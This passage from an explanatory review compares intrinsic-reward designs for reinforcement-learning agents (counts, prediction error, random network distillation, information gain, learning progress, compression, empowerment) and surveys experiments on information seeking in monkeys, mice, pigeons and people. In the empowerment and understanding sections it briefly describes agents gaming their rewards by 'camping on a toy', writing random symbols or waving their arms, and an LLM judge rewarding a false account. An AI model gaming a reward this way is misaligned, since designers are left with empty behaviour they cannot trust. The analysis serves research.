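If C's first toss is heads, the agent becomes 90% sure that the coin favours heads. It then expects heads with a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and the average surprise of the next toss falls to 0.68 bits. Tails has the mirror-image effect. With more presses, the average surprise levels off at 0.47 bits, because the coin is still random once the agent knows its bias.

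The agent can learn only from C. The count bonus does not distinguish between the levers, and the surprise reward is higher for B than for C from the second press on.

### Visit counts

A count bonus is usually 1/n or 1/√n, where n is the number of times the agent has visited a state. In a small grid, a table of counts is enough. With camera images, almost every state occurs only once, so the table is useless. The usual substitute is a pseudo-count, a rough estimate of how many similar images the agent has encountered before. A model learns how likely each image is, and the pseudo-count is calculated from how much the model's estimate for an image changes after training on that image.

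The result depends on what the agent counts. If it counts presses, lever B's bonus fades as fast as the others. If it counts images and a television showing static replaces lever B, every image is new, so the bonus never fades.

### Prediction error and the noisy television

In 1991 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding an agent for its prediction errors. Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, write this reward as

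r = ‖ŝ − s′‖

where s′ is the next state, ŝ is the agent's prediction of it, and the bars measure the distance between them. The agent has to learn a world model, which predicts the next state from the current state and the action. Its errors are usually large where it has little experience, so the reward sends it to unfamiliar places.

Errors are also large where the world is random. An agent with this reward would press lever B forever, and a television showing static would attract it even more. Researchers call this the noisy-television problem. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) gives the more natural example of leaves moving in a breeze. An agent that tries to predict every pixel will always be curious about the leaves, although their movement doesn't affect it.

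Their solution is to predict only what bears on the agent's actions:

1. A network turns each state s into a short list of numbers, its features φ(s).
2. An inverse model looks at the features of two successive states and guesses which action the agent took between them. Training on this task shapes the features.
3. A forward model predicts the features of the next state from the current features and the action.
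4. The reward is the forward model's error, (η/2)‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖², where φ̂ is the prediction and η sets the scale.

The leaves don't help predict whether the agent turned left, so training doesn't push the features to include them. With this reward and no game score, an agent got through a good part of the first level of Super Mario Bros.

The features can leave out things that affect the agent but lie beyond its control, such as another driver's car, because the inverse model can predict the agent's action without them. Pathak and colleagues wanted the features to cover such things. The features can also include noise that they should leave out. If pressing lever B always sets the coin spinning, a spinning coin shows that the agent pressed B, so the coin becomes part of the features.

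Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) tested this weakness in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, using a nine-room maze. The agent started in one room and got a reward of 1 for reaching the farthest room. With only that reward, it never found the goal. With a bonus for prediction error, it usually learned to reach the goal every time. The researchers then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an action that switched to a random channel. Learning became drastically slower, both with inverse-model features and with features from a random network. In long runs, the agents sometimes still learned to reach the goal consistently.

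In most of the games in the same study, randomness caused no such trouble. Agents rewarded only for prediction error, with inverse-model features, scored higher than random play in about 75% of the Atari games. In Breakout, they learned to keep the ball in play because losing sent them back to the start, which they could already predict. When two curious agents played Pong against each other, their rallies grew long enough to break the game's emulator. Curiosity rewards and scores tend to rise together in games because designers deliberately put new things in the path of a player who is doing well. In a few games, however, including Ice Hockey, curious agents did worse than random ones.

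### A question with a fixed answer

Random network distillation replaces the question "what happens next?" with one that has a fixed answer. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, start with a neural network f whose weights are random and never change. A second network, f̂, learns to reproduce its output for every image x that the agent sees, and the bonus is

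r = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

The output of f means nothing, but f̂ reproduces it better for images like those it has trained on, so a larger error indicates a more novel image. Burda and colleagues checked this by training f̂ on handwritten digits, mostly zeros with a few examples of another digit. Its error on the other digit fell as they added more examples of it.

"Exploration by Random Network Distillation" lists four causes of prediction error: too little data, randomness, a model that lacks the information or capacity to predict, and training that fails to find the best model. Only an error from too little data indicates novelty. The paper's method trains a network f̂ to predict the output of a fixed, randomly initialized network f. This removes randomness and inadequate models as causes, because f always gives the same output for the same input and f̂ can have the same structure as f.

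However, it removes randomness only from the answer. Lever B has two possible images, heads and tails, and f̂ soon learns both. Static produces a new image every time, and f̂ has to predict the answer for each one. *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) points out two more drawbacks, which are that the random network needs a suitable starting point and that the bonus disappears over time as f̂ learns to generalise. An agent may then lose its bonus for places it has never visited. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) tries to make the bonus more consistent by drawing the target from a normal distribution for each state.

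### Information gain

Information gain depends on how far an observation changes the agent's beliefs. If m stands for each model of the world that the agent considers possible and o for the observation, the gain is

IG = Σ P(m | o) log₂ [P(m | o) / P(m)]

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new beliefs from the old ones. C's first toss changes the beliefs from 50–50 to 90–10, so the gain is 0.9 log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.5) = 0.53 bits.

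The average gain also equals the average surprise minus the surprise that would remain if the agent knew the true model. For C that is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53, and for B it is 1 − 1 = 0. In principle, subtracting the unavoidable surprise solves the noisy-television problem. Researchers use the term "aleatoric uncertainty" for the unavoidable part and "epistemic uncertainty" for the part that learning can remove.

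Some methods instead reward the fall in the agent's uncertainty. On average this reward equals the divergence, but the two can differ for a single result. Suppose C shows heads and then tails, so the agent's belief goes from 90–10 back to 50–50. The divergence is 0.74 bits, but the agent's uncertainty has risen from 0.47 bits to 1, so the reward would be −0.53. *Hierarchical Belief Modeling for Zero-Shot Opponent Adaptation in Partially Observable Multi-Agent Navigation* (2026) uses the fall in uncertainty as a bonus in a game with hidden settings and relics. The calculation is simple because each belief is either a bell curve or a single probability. The weight of the bonus declines from match to match, so that the agent explores early and uses what it knows later.

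A designer also has to decide what the information should be about. In *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, Belikov (2026) considers an agent that earns reward for learning the current state of the world. Each throw of a fair die gives this agent log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits, because it learns which face came up. Similarly, lever B would give it 1 bit per press forever. A reward for information gain ignores the noisy television only if it counts information about lasting rules, not passing events.

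### Why it is hard to compute

With two possible coins, an agent can update its beliefs exactly. If its world model is a neural network, which may have millions of weights, each setting of those weights is a possible model. An observation changes the probability of every setting, and finding the new probabilities requires an integral over all the settings that has no exact formula. To choose an action, the agent must also average over everything it might observe.

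Variational methods replace the true beliefs with a simpler distribution, such as a separate bell curve for each weight, and adjust it to fit the data. The reward is how far the distribution moves. The best-known example is *VIME* (2016), and *Information Maximizing Exploration with a Latent Dynamics Model* (2018) applies a similar method to a compressed version of the state. Separate bell curves cannot represent a belief such as "either both of these weights are high or both are low", so the measured information gain may be wrong.

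A variational method that needs less computation gives each state a probabilistic code and rewards the agent according to how far that code diverges from a standard bell curve. *LLM-Driven Intrinsic Motivation for Sparse Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Quadros, Silva and Alves, 2025) combines this reward with a language model's rating of how helpful each state is. The bell curve stays the same throughout training, so the divergence does not measure how much the agent's beliefs have just changed. A state with an unusual code could keep earning reward long after it became familiar. With the divergence reward alone, one of three agents learned a key-and-door puzzle well, one moderately and one not at all. With the rating added, two learned moderately and one hardly at all. Three runs of each are too few to tell whether the rating helped.

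### Disagreement between models

Another approximation trains several models on the same data from different random starting points and rewards the agent where their predictions differ. If half the models predict heads for lever C with a probability of 0.9 and the other half with 0.1, the variance of their predictions is 0.16. If the lever then lands heads and, after training on that result, nine in ten models predict 0.9, the variance falls to about 0.06. All the models predict 0.5 for lever B, so the agent earns no reward for pulling it, even though its outcome is random. *InDRiVE* (2025) uses disagreement to collect experience for a driving model before giving the agent any driving task.

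Disagreement among models is a useful reward only if the models stay different where they lack data. *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators* (2026) measured disagreement among several predictions of value and found a variance of about one ten-millionth. Models that learn from the same targets can become similar, so they may agree even when they are wrong. The paper instead uses a bonus based on pseudo-counts, citing a proof that information gain is at most 1/N̂, where N̂ is the pseudo-count. Information gain must therefore be small in familiar states, where the pseudo-count is high, but it isn't necessarily large in unfamiliar ones.

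Disagreement can also count the same information more than once. Many agents plan by imagining a short series of steps with a world model that isn't updated during the plan. An agent that imagines pressing C three times would therefore credit itself with 0.53 bits for each press, or 1.59 in total, although it has only one bit to learn, which is the way the coin leans. The correct values are 0.53, 0.21 and 0.12, because the agent would learn less from each press than from the one before.

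Joseph, Fechner and colleagues (2026), in *CIG*, build this correction into the reward. At each imagined step t, the agent receives

r = log(disagreement at t + noise − disagreement already explained by earlier steps)

The last term removes most of the reward if the models disagree at step t in the same pattern as at an earlier step, but the agent gets nearly the full amount if the pattern is new. The noise term keeps small disagreements from mattering much.

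In a maze of seven rooms, agents with this reward succeeded about ten times as often as agents with Plan2Explore, an earlier method that uses the same set of models but scores each step separately. In a maze with obstructed doors, a method that rewards variety in the states visited succeeded about twice as often as CIG. Joseph and colleagues added a random distraction that the agent could trigger, like the television with a remote control. With this distraction, the methods based on disagreement still succeeded, while the others almost never did. Each result comes from five training runs.

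Language models that search for documents can use a similar measure. *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward* (2026) has a model write several answers to a question before and after it reads new evidence. A second model groups the answers by meaning, and the reward is the fall in uncertainty across the groups. If ten answers split 5–5 before reading and 9–1 afterwards, uncertainty falls from 1 bit to 0.47 bits, so the reward is 0.53 bits. A false document that produced a 9–1 split in favor of a wrong answer would earn the same reward, so this reward needs to be combined with one for correct answers.

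### Learning progress

In the simplest version of Schmidhuber's reward for improving predictions, also from 1991, the agent updates its world model on what has just happened and earns the fall in error:

r = e(old model) − e(new model)

Here e is the error on the latest step. In 2007, Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and Frédéric Kaplan used this idea to reward activities in which errors fall over time. The agent needs only two error measurements instead of a probability for every possible model. In principle, it should leave both levers, because its predictions for lever A need no improvement and its predictions for lever B can't improve.

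Testing the new model on the observation it has just learned from gives a misleading result. Suppose a program predicts 0.5 for lever B, where heads is 1 and tails is 0, and moves its prediction a tenth of the way toward each result. After heads it predicts 0.55. Its error on that toss has fallen from 0.5 to 0.45, so it earns a reward of 0.05, although it predicts the next toss no better. With a constant learning rate, it will earn an average of 0.05 per toss forever.

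Hou, An and Du (*Beyond Noisy-TVs*, 2025) avoid this by testing the current model on a new observation before training on it. A second network predicts the error the previous version of the model would have made, and the reward is the difference between the logarithms of the two errors. For lever B the old and new errors are equal on average, so the reward averages zero. Hou and colleagues report that agents using this reward explored more of a 3D maze with noisy images, and scored higher in noisy versions of Atari games, than agents using other methods.

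They also prove, under certain assumptions about the noise, that the average reward is at least a fixed positive multiple of the information gain, so it is zero only if the gain is zero. They call the reward a monotone indicator of information gain, which is a stronger claim than the inequality supports. The inequality guarantees a large reward when the gain is large, but it also allows a large reward when the gain is small.

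Learning progress also differs from information gain in the lever example. C's first press gives 0.53 bits of information but improves the next prediction by only 0.32 bits. Over many presses the agent gains one bit, because it learns which coin it has, but its average surprise falls by only 0.53 bits, from 1 to 0.47. Progress can be hard to detect at first. A beginner may practise for weeks before making fewer mistakes, and this reward would give them no reason to continue until then.

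An agent can even make progress by forgetting, if it gets worse at predicting one thing while learning another and then relearns the first. Bhaskara and Wang deal with this by adding up the change in error over everything the agent has experienced, so that forgetting costs as much as relearning earns. Recalculating all those errors at every step would take too long, but the ones in between cancel, as they do for shaping bonuses, which leaves the first error on each step minus the last. Without discounting, the total reward is therefore the same if each step earns

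r = e(now) − e(after all training)

The agent cannot know its final error, so a second network, the critic, learns to predict it. The critic only has to learn how hard something is to predict, which is easier than predicting the thing itself. If error is measured as surprise, then with a perfect critic, the first press of lever C would earn a reward of 1 − 0.47 = 0.53, which equals the expected information gain.

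Bhaskara and Wang compared these rewards on a grid of 900 cells. Each cell in one half always displays the same pattern of 200 black and white pixels, and each cell in the other half displays a new random pattern on every visit. After 35,000 steps, they measured how well the agent's world model predicted the fixed patterns:

| Reward | Average final error on the fixed patterns |
|---|---|
| Prediction error | 7.11 |
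| Random network distillation, given the pattern | 6.84 |
| Visit counts | 5.59 |
| One-step learning progress | 2.94 |
| None (random moves) | 2.35 |
| Random network distillation, given the location | 2.22 |
| Error minus the critic's estimate | 1.86 |
| Error minus the true noise level | 1.74 |

A model that predicted grey for every pixel would have an error of √200 × 0.5 = 7.07. The agent rewarded for prediction error had therefore learned almost nothing about the learnable half of the grid. The two versions of random network distillation used the same formula, but the one that received the patterns got stuck on the static.

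One-step learning progress did worse than moving at random. Bhaskara and Wang attribute this to the noise in a reward based on a single observation, and the false progress on random tosses described above may also have contributed. Visit counts did far worse than distillation from the location, which is odd because that distillation works much like a count. Details of the training may therefore explain some of the differences. Random movement is also unusually effective in a grid without walls. Nobody has yet shown how well the critic works with camera images or in large games.

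### Compression progress

Schmidhuber later described curiosity as a search for shorter descriptions of experience. By a result of Claude Shannon's, the best code for a result with probability p uses −log₂ p bits, which is also its surprise. The length L of a coded history is thus the sum of all its surprises, and compression progress is

r = L(history, old model) − L(history, new model)

A strict version adds the size of the model's description to both lengths, because otherwise the model could memorise the history.

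Suppose an agent has pressed lever C 100 times and seen 90 heads. If it treats heads and tails as equally likely, it needs 100 bits to record the results. Once it notices the bias, each head takes 0.15 bits and each tail 3.32, or 47 bits in all. Its reward is the 53 bits saved, minus the bits needed to describe the bias. Lever B's results always take 100 bits and lever A's take none, so neither lever can produce a reward.

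For a single coin, this adds little to learning progress, since shorter codes and better predictions are the same thing. The difference is greater when a simple rule lies behind complicated data. A fourth lever might produce a million results that look like coin tosses but come from a program a few lines long. An agent that found the program could replace the million bits with those few lines and would receive a reward of almost a million bits at once. This is much closer to what people mean by understanding than a slow fall in prediction error is.

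No general method can find the shortest program that produces given data. A practical agent can compress only as well as its own learning method allows, and a sequence whose rule it cannot find looks the same to it as lever B. The reward also depends on how much data the agent has already collected. Noticing C's bias after 1,000 presses would save about 530 bits instead of 53, so an agent that could choose when to learn would earn more reward by waiting.

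An agent may also seek things that are easy to compress. Belikov discusses a related reward for an agent that draws pictures, based on how well one part of a picture predicts another. Blank pictures earn nothing because they contain no variation, and random dots earn nothing because one part doesn't predict the others. But an agent could score well by drawing the same checkerboard every time, or by drawing barcodes. If the reward is for compression progress, the agent at least stops earning it for checkerboards once it has learned the pattern.

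### Control

Empowerment measures how much an agent's choice of action can affect what happens next:

E(s) = max I(A; S′ | s)

An agent's empowerment in state s is the maximum of I(A; S′ | s) over all ways of choosing actions. I(A; S′ | s) is the mutual information between the action A and the next state S′, which is the number of bits that knowing one gives about the other when the agent starts in s. If four moves lead to four different squares, empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. In a corner where two of the moves run into a wall and leave the agent in place, there are only three possible next states, so empowerment is log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits.

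Suppose the levers now work a lamp, which stays off unless the agent presses a lever and gets heads. With lever A, the agent controls whether the lamp lights, so empowerment is 1 bit. With lever B, pressing lights the lamp only half the time, so empowerment is 0.32 bits. Lever C also gives 0.32 bits until the agent learns the coin's bias. Empowerment then rises to 0.76 bits if the coin favours heads, or falls to 0.05 bits if it favours tails. Empowerment ranks lever A highest, although its outcome is never surprising and the agent has nothing to learn from it. This gives the agent a reason to use what it has learned, whereas the curiosity rewards fade for anything the agent has mastered.

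Computing empowerment exactly requires knowing the effects of every action. A common approximation uses an inverse model like the one Pathak and colleagues used for their features, and gives the agent

r = log q(a | s, s′) − log π(a | s)

where π(a | s) is the probability that the policy chose the action and q(a | s, s′) is the probability the inverse model assigns to it after seeing the result. If the agent picks one of four actions at random and the result makes clear which one, the reward is log₂ 1 − log₂ 0.25 = 2 bits. If the result reveals nothing, q is also 0.25 and the reward is zero. On average this reward is never more than the true empowerment.

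Looking only one step ahead can miss control completely. Belikov describes a machine that outputs 1 after two button presses if they differ and 0 if they match. For an agent that chooses at random and forgets its first press, neither press alone has a detectable effect, but together they control one bit.

The more serious problem is what Belikov calls "camping on a toy". A switch with many settings gives an agent a lot of control, so the agent may keep flipping it forever. A robot with a notebook could earn reward by writing random symbols, since anyone reading the notebook could tell what it had done. Two agents could earn reward by exchanging meaningless messages, provided each replied predictably. Belikov doubts that a better formula can solve this and suggests giving agents limited energy and making their movements less reliable as the energy runs out. To keep control, an agent would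 then have to leave its toy and find food. He proposes experiments to test this but reports no results.

Yu and colleagues describe a related use of mutual information, in which an agent learns a set of skills and earns reward when an observer could tell from its path which skill it was using. This can produce varied behaviour, but an agent could earn the reward by waving its arms in a different pattern for each skill.

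### Is any of this understanding?

Sutton asked for a reward for the agent's increasing understanding of its environment. A good definition of understanding should cover more than accurate prediction. Lange and Kording (2025), in *Causality in the human niche*, argue that people build models of the world to act in it, so these models have to distinguish doing something from observing it. They give an example in which the students who spend the least time on homework get the best grades. A model that has learned this pattern can predict grades and compress a table of them, but it would be wrong to conclude from the pattern that a struggling student should do less homework.

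Curious agents have an advantage in learning about causes because they choose their own actions. An agent that learns to predict what follows when it presses a lever is learning about causes, as long as nothing else influences both its choice and the result. Choosing lever C to find out which coin it has is a simple case of what Lange and Kording call hypothesis-driven exploration, in which people act to discover which of their ideas is right. They connect it with the value people place on understanding for its own sake.

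People can use what they understand about one thing to make sense of another. Someone who knows how a bicycle's chain and gears work will find a clock easier to understand. Burda and colleagues tested something similar but much simpler by training agents on the first level of Super Mario Bros. with curiosity as the only reward, then moving them to other levels. Experience from the first level helped a lot on a level with the same daytime colours. On a level set at night, it helped agents with inverse-model features less and did not help agents with random features. The agents with random features had earned their reward by learning to predict the first level, but what they learned depended partly on its daytime colours.

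Information gain has a different weakness, because it measures how much beliefs change, not whether they become more accurate. Suppose lever C contains a fair coin, a possibility the agent has not considered. Before the first press, the agent expects heads with a probability of 0.5, which is correct. After one head, it expects heads with a probability of 0.82, which is wrong, and it earns 0.53 bits for the change. A language model asked to grade the agent's understanding can also reward false beliefs. *Sensi* reports that its judge gave high marks to a consistent but false account of a game.

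Compression progress comes closest, since a short description that covers a lot of experience usually captures some real structure. But it would still reward the pattern in the students' grades, and it applies only to experience the agent already has, whereas the night-time level tested what the agent could do with new experience. An experimenter can run such a test at any time, as Bhaskara and Wang did when they checked the world model on every cell with a fixed pattern, including cells the agent had not recently visited. The agent can check its predictions about a place only by going there, after which the place is no longer new.

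## Whether animals and people treat information as a reward

A programmer can write information gain into an agent's reward, but with animals and people we have to infer from their behaviour whether information is rewarding. Most information is useful, so the fact that they seek it doesn't by itself show that it is. Suppose one of two boxes contains £10 and you may open only one. A guess is worth £5 on average and knowing the right box makes it worth £10, so it makes sense to pay up to £5 to be told. Researchers call this instrumental information. If a lottery has already been drawn and you can do nothing with the result before this evening, learning it now is worth nothing in money. This is called non-instrumental information, and paying for it suggests that knowing is rewarding in some other way.

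The standard learning rule gives an agent no reason to give up reward to learn an outcome early. Suppose a reward of 1 or 0, equally likely, arrives in a few seconds. The expected return is 0.5 whether or not a signal reveals the outcome early. The signal only makes the prediction error of +0.5 or −0.5 occur at the signal instead of at the reward.

In one of Harlow's 1950 experiments, four monkeys had a mechanical puzzle in their cages for 12 days and got better at opening it without any food reward. This does not settle whether information was the reward, because the monkeys may have enjoyed either finding out how the puzzle worked or handling it. Later experiments varied only the information the subjects received.

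### Early news about water and money

In *Midbrain dopamine neurons signal preference for advance information about upcoming rewards* (Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka, 2009), two monkeys chose between two coloured targets by looking at one. Either choice gave them an equal chance of a large drink of water (about 1 ml) or a tiny one (0.04 ml). After they chose one colour, a shape showed which drink would come about two seconds later, but after they chose the other, the shape was random. One monkey chose the informative colour about 80% of the time and the other almost always.

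The monkeys might have used the early information to get their mouths ready for the water. To test this, the researchers ran a second version in which a later signal always revealed the size of the drink 1.5 seconds before it arrived, which left enough time to prepare. The monkeys still preferred to find out earlier, and when the researchers swapped the meanings of the colours, the monkeys switched to the other colour.

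The 47 dopamine neurons recorded tended to fire more for the colour that predicted information, even though both colours predicted the same amount of water. Under the standard theory, they should have responded to both colours equally. The difference in firing was larger in the monkey with the stronger preference for information, and in the other monkey it was larger on days when that monkey chose information more often. The researchers had selected neurons that also signalled the amount of water, so the result shows that the same neurons can respond to both water and information, but not how many do.

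Monkeys also gave up water to learn the results of gambles sooner in an experiment reported in *Orbitofrontal cortex uses distinct codes for different choice attributes* (Blanchard, Hayden and Bromberg-Martin, 2015). According to the University of Rochester, they gave up as much as 25% of the possible winnings.

Mice behave similarly. *Wouldn't you like to know?* (Thau, 2026) describes a study, published by Jennifer Bussell and colleagues in July 2026, in which thirsty mice chose between two ports with the same chance of water. At one port, an odour revealed whether water was coming. The mice chose that port 78% of the time, and still preferred it when it gave 4 to 6 microlitres less water.

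In *A neural mechanism for conserved value computations integrating information and rewards*, Bromberg-Martin, Feng and colleagues (2024) gave 565 people and four monkeys nearly the same task. Each offer showed four equally likely prizes, in coins for people and juice for monkeys. The offer's colour or texture showed whether the result would be revealed early. People chose the informative offer 69% of the time and would pay an average of 1 cent for it, or 17% of the average prize. One monkey would give up 16% of its average juice.

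The figure for people probably overstates how much they valued resolving uncertainty. They paid 1.06 cents for information about uncertain prizes, but they also paid 0.72 cents when the prize was certain. Bromberg-Martin and colleagues suggest that some people wanted confirmation that they would get the money. If so, people paid only about a third of a cent, or 6% of the average prize, to resolve uncertainty.

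### Bits or stakes

If information gain in bits were the reward, early news should be worth most when the outcomes are hardest to predict. Bromberg-Martin and colleagues tested this with two kinds of gamble, which would look like this for prizes between 0 and 10:

| Possible prizes | Range | Average surprise | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 10, equally likely | 10 | 1 bit | 5 |
| 0 (25%), 5 (50%) or 10 (25%) | 10 | 1.5 bits | 3.5 |

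Both people and monkeys valued news about the first gamble more, although news about the second contains more bits. The standard deviation, which measures how far prizes typically fall from their average, fitted their choices better than the number of bits or the range. This makes sense if they care about what is at stake, since the result of a coin toss carries one bit whether the prize is a penny or a house.

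Monkeys gave up the most for news about the amount of juice when the news came soon after their choice and several seconds before the juice, especially if the amount was very uncertain. In a separate experiment, 210 people on average preferred early news to late news.

### Relief, savouring and good surprises

One explanation is that uncertainty is unpleasant and information relieves it. The mice chose information more often when they had to wait longer for their drink. *Brain Cells Signaling the Value of Knowledge Discovered in Mice*, from Columbia's Zuckerman Institute, describes this as some evidence for this view.

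An older experiment with pigeons is hard to explain by relief from uncertainty. Gershman describes how Kendall (1974) let pigeons choose between two options. One always gave food, after a white light. The other gave food half the time, with a green light when food was coming and a red light when it was not. The pigeons preferred the second option, although it gave them half as much food. When the coloured lights no longer predicted anything, they strongly preferred the reliable option. A pigeon that only wanted to avoid uncertainty would have chosen the white light, which always meant food. A reward for information gain could explain the choice, since the coloured lights provide one bit and the white light none, but only if that bit is worth at least half a meal to the pigeon.

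The pigeons may instead have been attracted by good news. People can enjoy looking forward to a reward, which economists call savouring, but savouring alone doesn't explain a preference for early news. If the pleasure of waiting is proportional to the chance of a reward, and that chance starts at 50%, knowing early gives a pleasure of 1 half the time and 0 the other half, which averages to the same 0.5 as not knowing. To explain the preference, good news has to add more pleasure than bad news takes away. In the model tested in *The value of what's to come*, the surprise of good news increases the pleasure of anticipation. Brain scans showed that activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex followed the model's anticipation signal during the wait.

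The explanation from animal learning theory has the same structure. The green light becomes a secondary reward because food follows it, and its attraction outweighs any dislike of the red light. *Paradoxical choice and the reinforcing value of information* (Ajuwon, Ojeda and colleagues, 2022) tested this by changing which outcomes had a signal. Rats chose between two options with the same chance of food. They preferred the informative one when sounds announced both outcomes, when a sound announced only food, and even when a sound announced only that no food was coming, though they learned the preference more slowly in the last case. So signals of good news seem to matter more, but a preference for information can develop without them.

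Bromberg-Martin and colleagues found that monkeys and people both valued information more when the prize was uncertain, even though the monkeys mostly preferred risky offers and the people mostly avoided them. Among the people, this held for those who liked risk, those who disliked it and those who seemed indifferent to it. These results count against the idea that early news is attractive only because people and animals give good outcomes too much weight, since that would predict that a liking for news goes with a liking for gambling.

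Gershman explains the pigeons' choice by prediction errors. If the pigeons underestimate what the food is worth, they can expect more good surprises than bad ones, so they should want those surprises early. He suggests that a long delay between light and food leads to such underestimates, which would fit the finding that pigeons mostly make this choice when the delay is long. But savouring also predicts a stronger preference when the wait is longer, and so does relief from uncertainty if the animal would otherwise be left guessing. We therefore can't tell from the effect of delay which explanation is right.

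Information may also be attractive because it is usually useful outside the laboratory. An animal that learned this during its life should gradually unlearn it in these tasks, but one of Bromberg-Martin's monkeys kept preferring early news across more than 87,000 trials. Evolution could instead have made the preference innate. Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka propose that learning from prediction errors works better when signals arrive early, so an animal that learns this way benefits from seeking places with informative signals.

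### News that people avoid

A child of someone with Huntington disease, a fatal brain disease, has a 50% chance of inheriting it. A genetic test can show whether they did years before any symptoms, so it provides one bit of information, the most that a yes-or-no question can. The result would also help someone decide whether to have children or when to retire. Even so, Emily Oster and colleagues reported in 2013 that few people at risk take the test. Gershman adds that people at risk tend to underestimate their chance of having the disease.

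A reward for information gain cannot explain this, because information gain is never negative. Using the standard deviation instead makes the problem worse, because the stakes are very high. Gershman's account does predict it, since people who are too optimistic can expect the truth to disappoint them. He also cites a 2011 study by David Eil and Justin Rao, in which people who had been given a hint of bad news tended to avoid learning how others had rated their looks or how they had scored on an intelligence test.

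A simpler solution is to give the content of the news its own term. In *Neurocomputational mechanisms underlying the subjective value of information*, the value of information to a person is

k_I I + k_W W

where I is the expected reduction in uncertainty, W reflects how good the news is expected to be, and the two ks are that person's weights. If W can be negative, someone who expects bad news may prefer not to know, even if they are curious.

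Yet people sometimes seek bad news. *The neural encoding of information prediction errors during non-instrumental information seeking* cites experiments in which people wanted useless advance information about unpleasant events as well as pleasant ones. People in a laboratory usually find out soon anyway, so they are choosing when to know, whereas someone at risk of Huntington disease may be choosing between learning the answer now and keeping hope for many years.

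### Answers worth a shock

Savouring an expected prize cannot explain why people want answers to questions that carry no prize. Min Jeong Kang and colleagues (2009) asked students trivia questions and had them rate their curiosity and their confidence in their guesses. Curiosity was highest at moderate confidence and lower when people had no idea or felt sure. After a wrong guess, people were more likely to remember the right answer one to two weeks later if they had been curious about it. In another experiment, participants were more willing to spend scarce tokens or time to get an answer when they were more curious.

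If the reward is measured in bits, it is hard to explain why people who have no idea of the answer to a trivia question are not very curious about it, since they have the most to learn. They may expect the answer to mean little to them, which would fit a reward for learning progress better. Trivia is also not strictly useless, since the answer might come up in conversation.

In 2020, Johnny Lau and colleagues compared curiosity with hunger. They showed people magic tricks, trivia questions and pictures of food, then offered a gamble. If people won, they might learn the secret or answer, or get the food. If they lost, they might get an electric shock. People gambled more often when they were more curious or wanted the food more, and activity in the striatum was linked to accepting the gamble for both curiosity and food. *Broad brain networks support curiosity-motivated incidental learning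 of naturalistic dynamic stimuli* lists this among several findings that people make sacrifices for information they can't use, including some in which doing so led to regret.

### Choosing what to learn

Learning a skill takes many attempts, unlike getting early news or the answer to a trivia question. *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration* (Ten, Kaushik and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people choose activities in which they are improving. In an online game, 382 people guessed which of two foods various monsters liked. Three of the four monster families followed rules of increasing difficulty, and the fourth had random preferences that nobody could learn. After 15 practice guesses on each family, people made 250 more guesses, choosing a family each time. Half of them knew that a test would follow.

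The researchers modelled the attraction of family i as

U_i = w_PC PC_i + w_LP LP_i

where PC is the share of correct answers in the last 15 guesses and LP, the learning progress, is the change between the earlier and later parts of those guesses. The model with both terms fitted better than either term alone for more than 70% of people. Those whose choices depended mainly on progress spent less time on the random family than those who simply sought difficulty, and 64% of them mastered all three learnable families, compared with 35%.

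This is good evidence that people notice their progress, but weaker evidence that progress generally attracts them. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average weight on progress was 0.06 in one group and 0.08 in the other, with a standard deviation of more than 0.6 in both. So many people must have had negative weights, which means they tended to leave an activity when their performance was changing. The people who expected a test spent 37% of their guesses on the random family, more than the 25% expected if they had picked families at random.

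Other experiments found a clearer attraction to learning progress. In *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, by Poli, Meyer and colleagues, adults stayed longer in an environment when they were learning more from it. In *Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty* (Poli, Meyer and colleagues, 2024), 102 four-year-olds guessed where characters were hiding on a touchscreen. The children chose characters that were newer to them and offered more learning progress.

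### A noisy television for people

In *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025) built a maze of 61 pictures to separate the effects of novelty, surprise and information gain. People moved between pictures by clicking one of three discs. A short path led to a goal, wrong turns led to traps, and one side branch led to 50 pictures that followed one another at random. Like the noisy television, this branch should keep attracting an agent that seeks surprise but not one that seeks information gain. It should also keep attracting an agent that seeks novelty, because its visits are spread over 50 pictures, so each stays fairly unfamiliar.

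People had to reach a goal five times. They knew that there were three goals, worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs, but in practice they could reach only one of them. Those who had found the 2-franc goal kept searching the random branch, and their searches did not get shorter over the next four rounds. This could be sensible, since they knew that better goals existed. But some people who had found the 4-franc goal also went back to the random branch, even though no goal was worth more.

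For most of the 57 people analysed, the novelty-seeking model fitted best, followed by the model based on information gain. The novelty model also fitted best in each of the three groups. Confusion about the maze doesn't seem to explain the result, because 30 people could later draw the entire path to the goal. But the novelty model is far from complete. With about 30 parameters, it predicted just over 40% of choices in the first round and just over 60% in the last, compared with 33% for guessing.

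*Novelty is not surprise* reports an earlier experiment in a maze without randomness, and its results also favoured novelty. The paper suggests that people might seek uncertainty instead if their task were to draw an accurate map. That is plausible, because people in both mazes were looking for a goal, and it is reasonable to look for one in unfamiliar places.

Franziska Brändle and colleagues (2023) found signs of empowerment in the choices of 29,493 players of *Little Alchemy 2*. Players start with four elements and combine them to create up to 720 objects. They preferred combinations that were likely to succeed, and also ones likely to produce objects they could use to make many more. The second preference disappeared in a version without recognisable objects, where players could not use their knowledge of the world to guess what an object might lead to. The researchers measured empowerment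 by counting future possibilities, which is simpler than using its formula.

So no single formula fits all these choices. Novelty has the best support in the mazes, a mixture of success and progress in the monster game, and something like empowerment in the alchemy game. The evidence is against pure information gain in bits, because the stakes affect the value of news, people avoid some news, and they keep returning to outcomes they have had time to recognise as random. People may still value information gain to some extent, since it had the second-best support in the mazes and they may be bad at estimating it.

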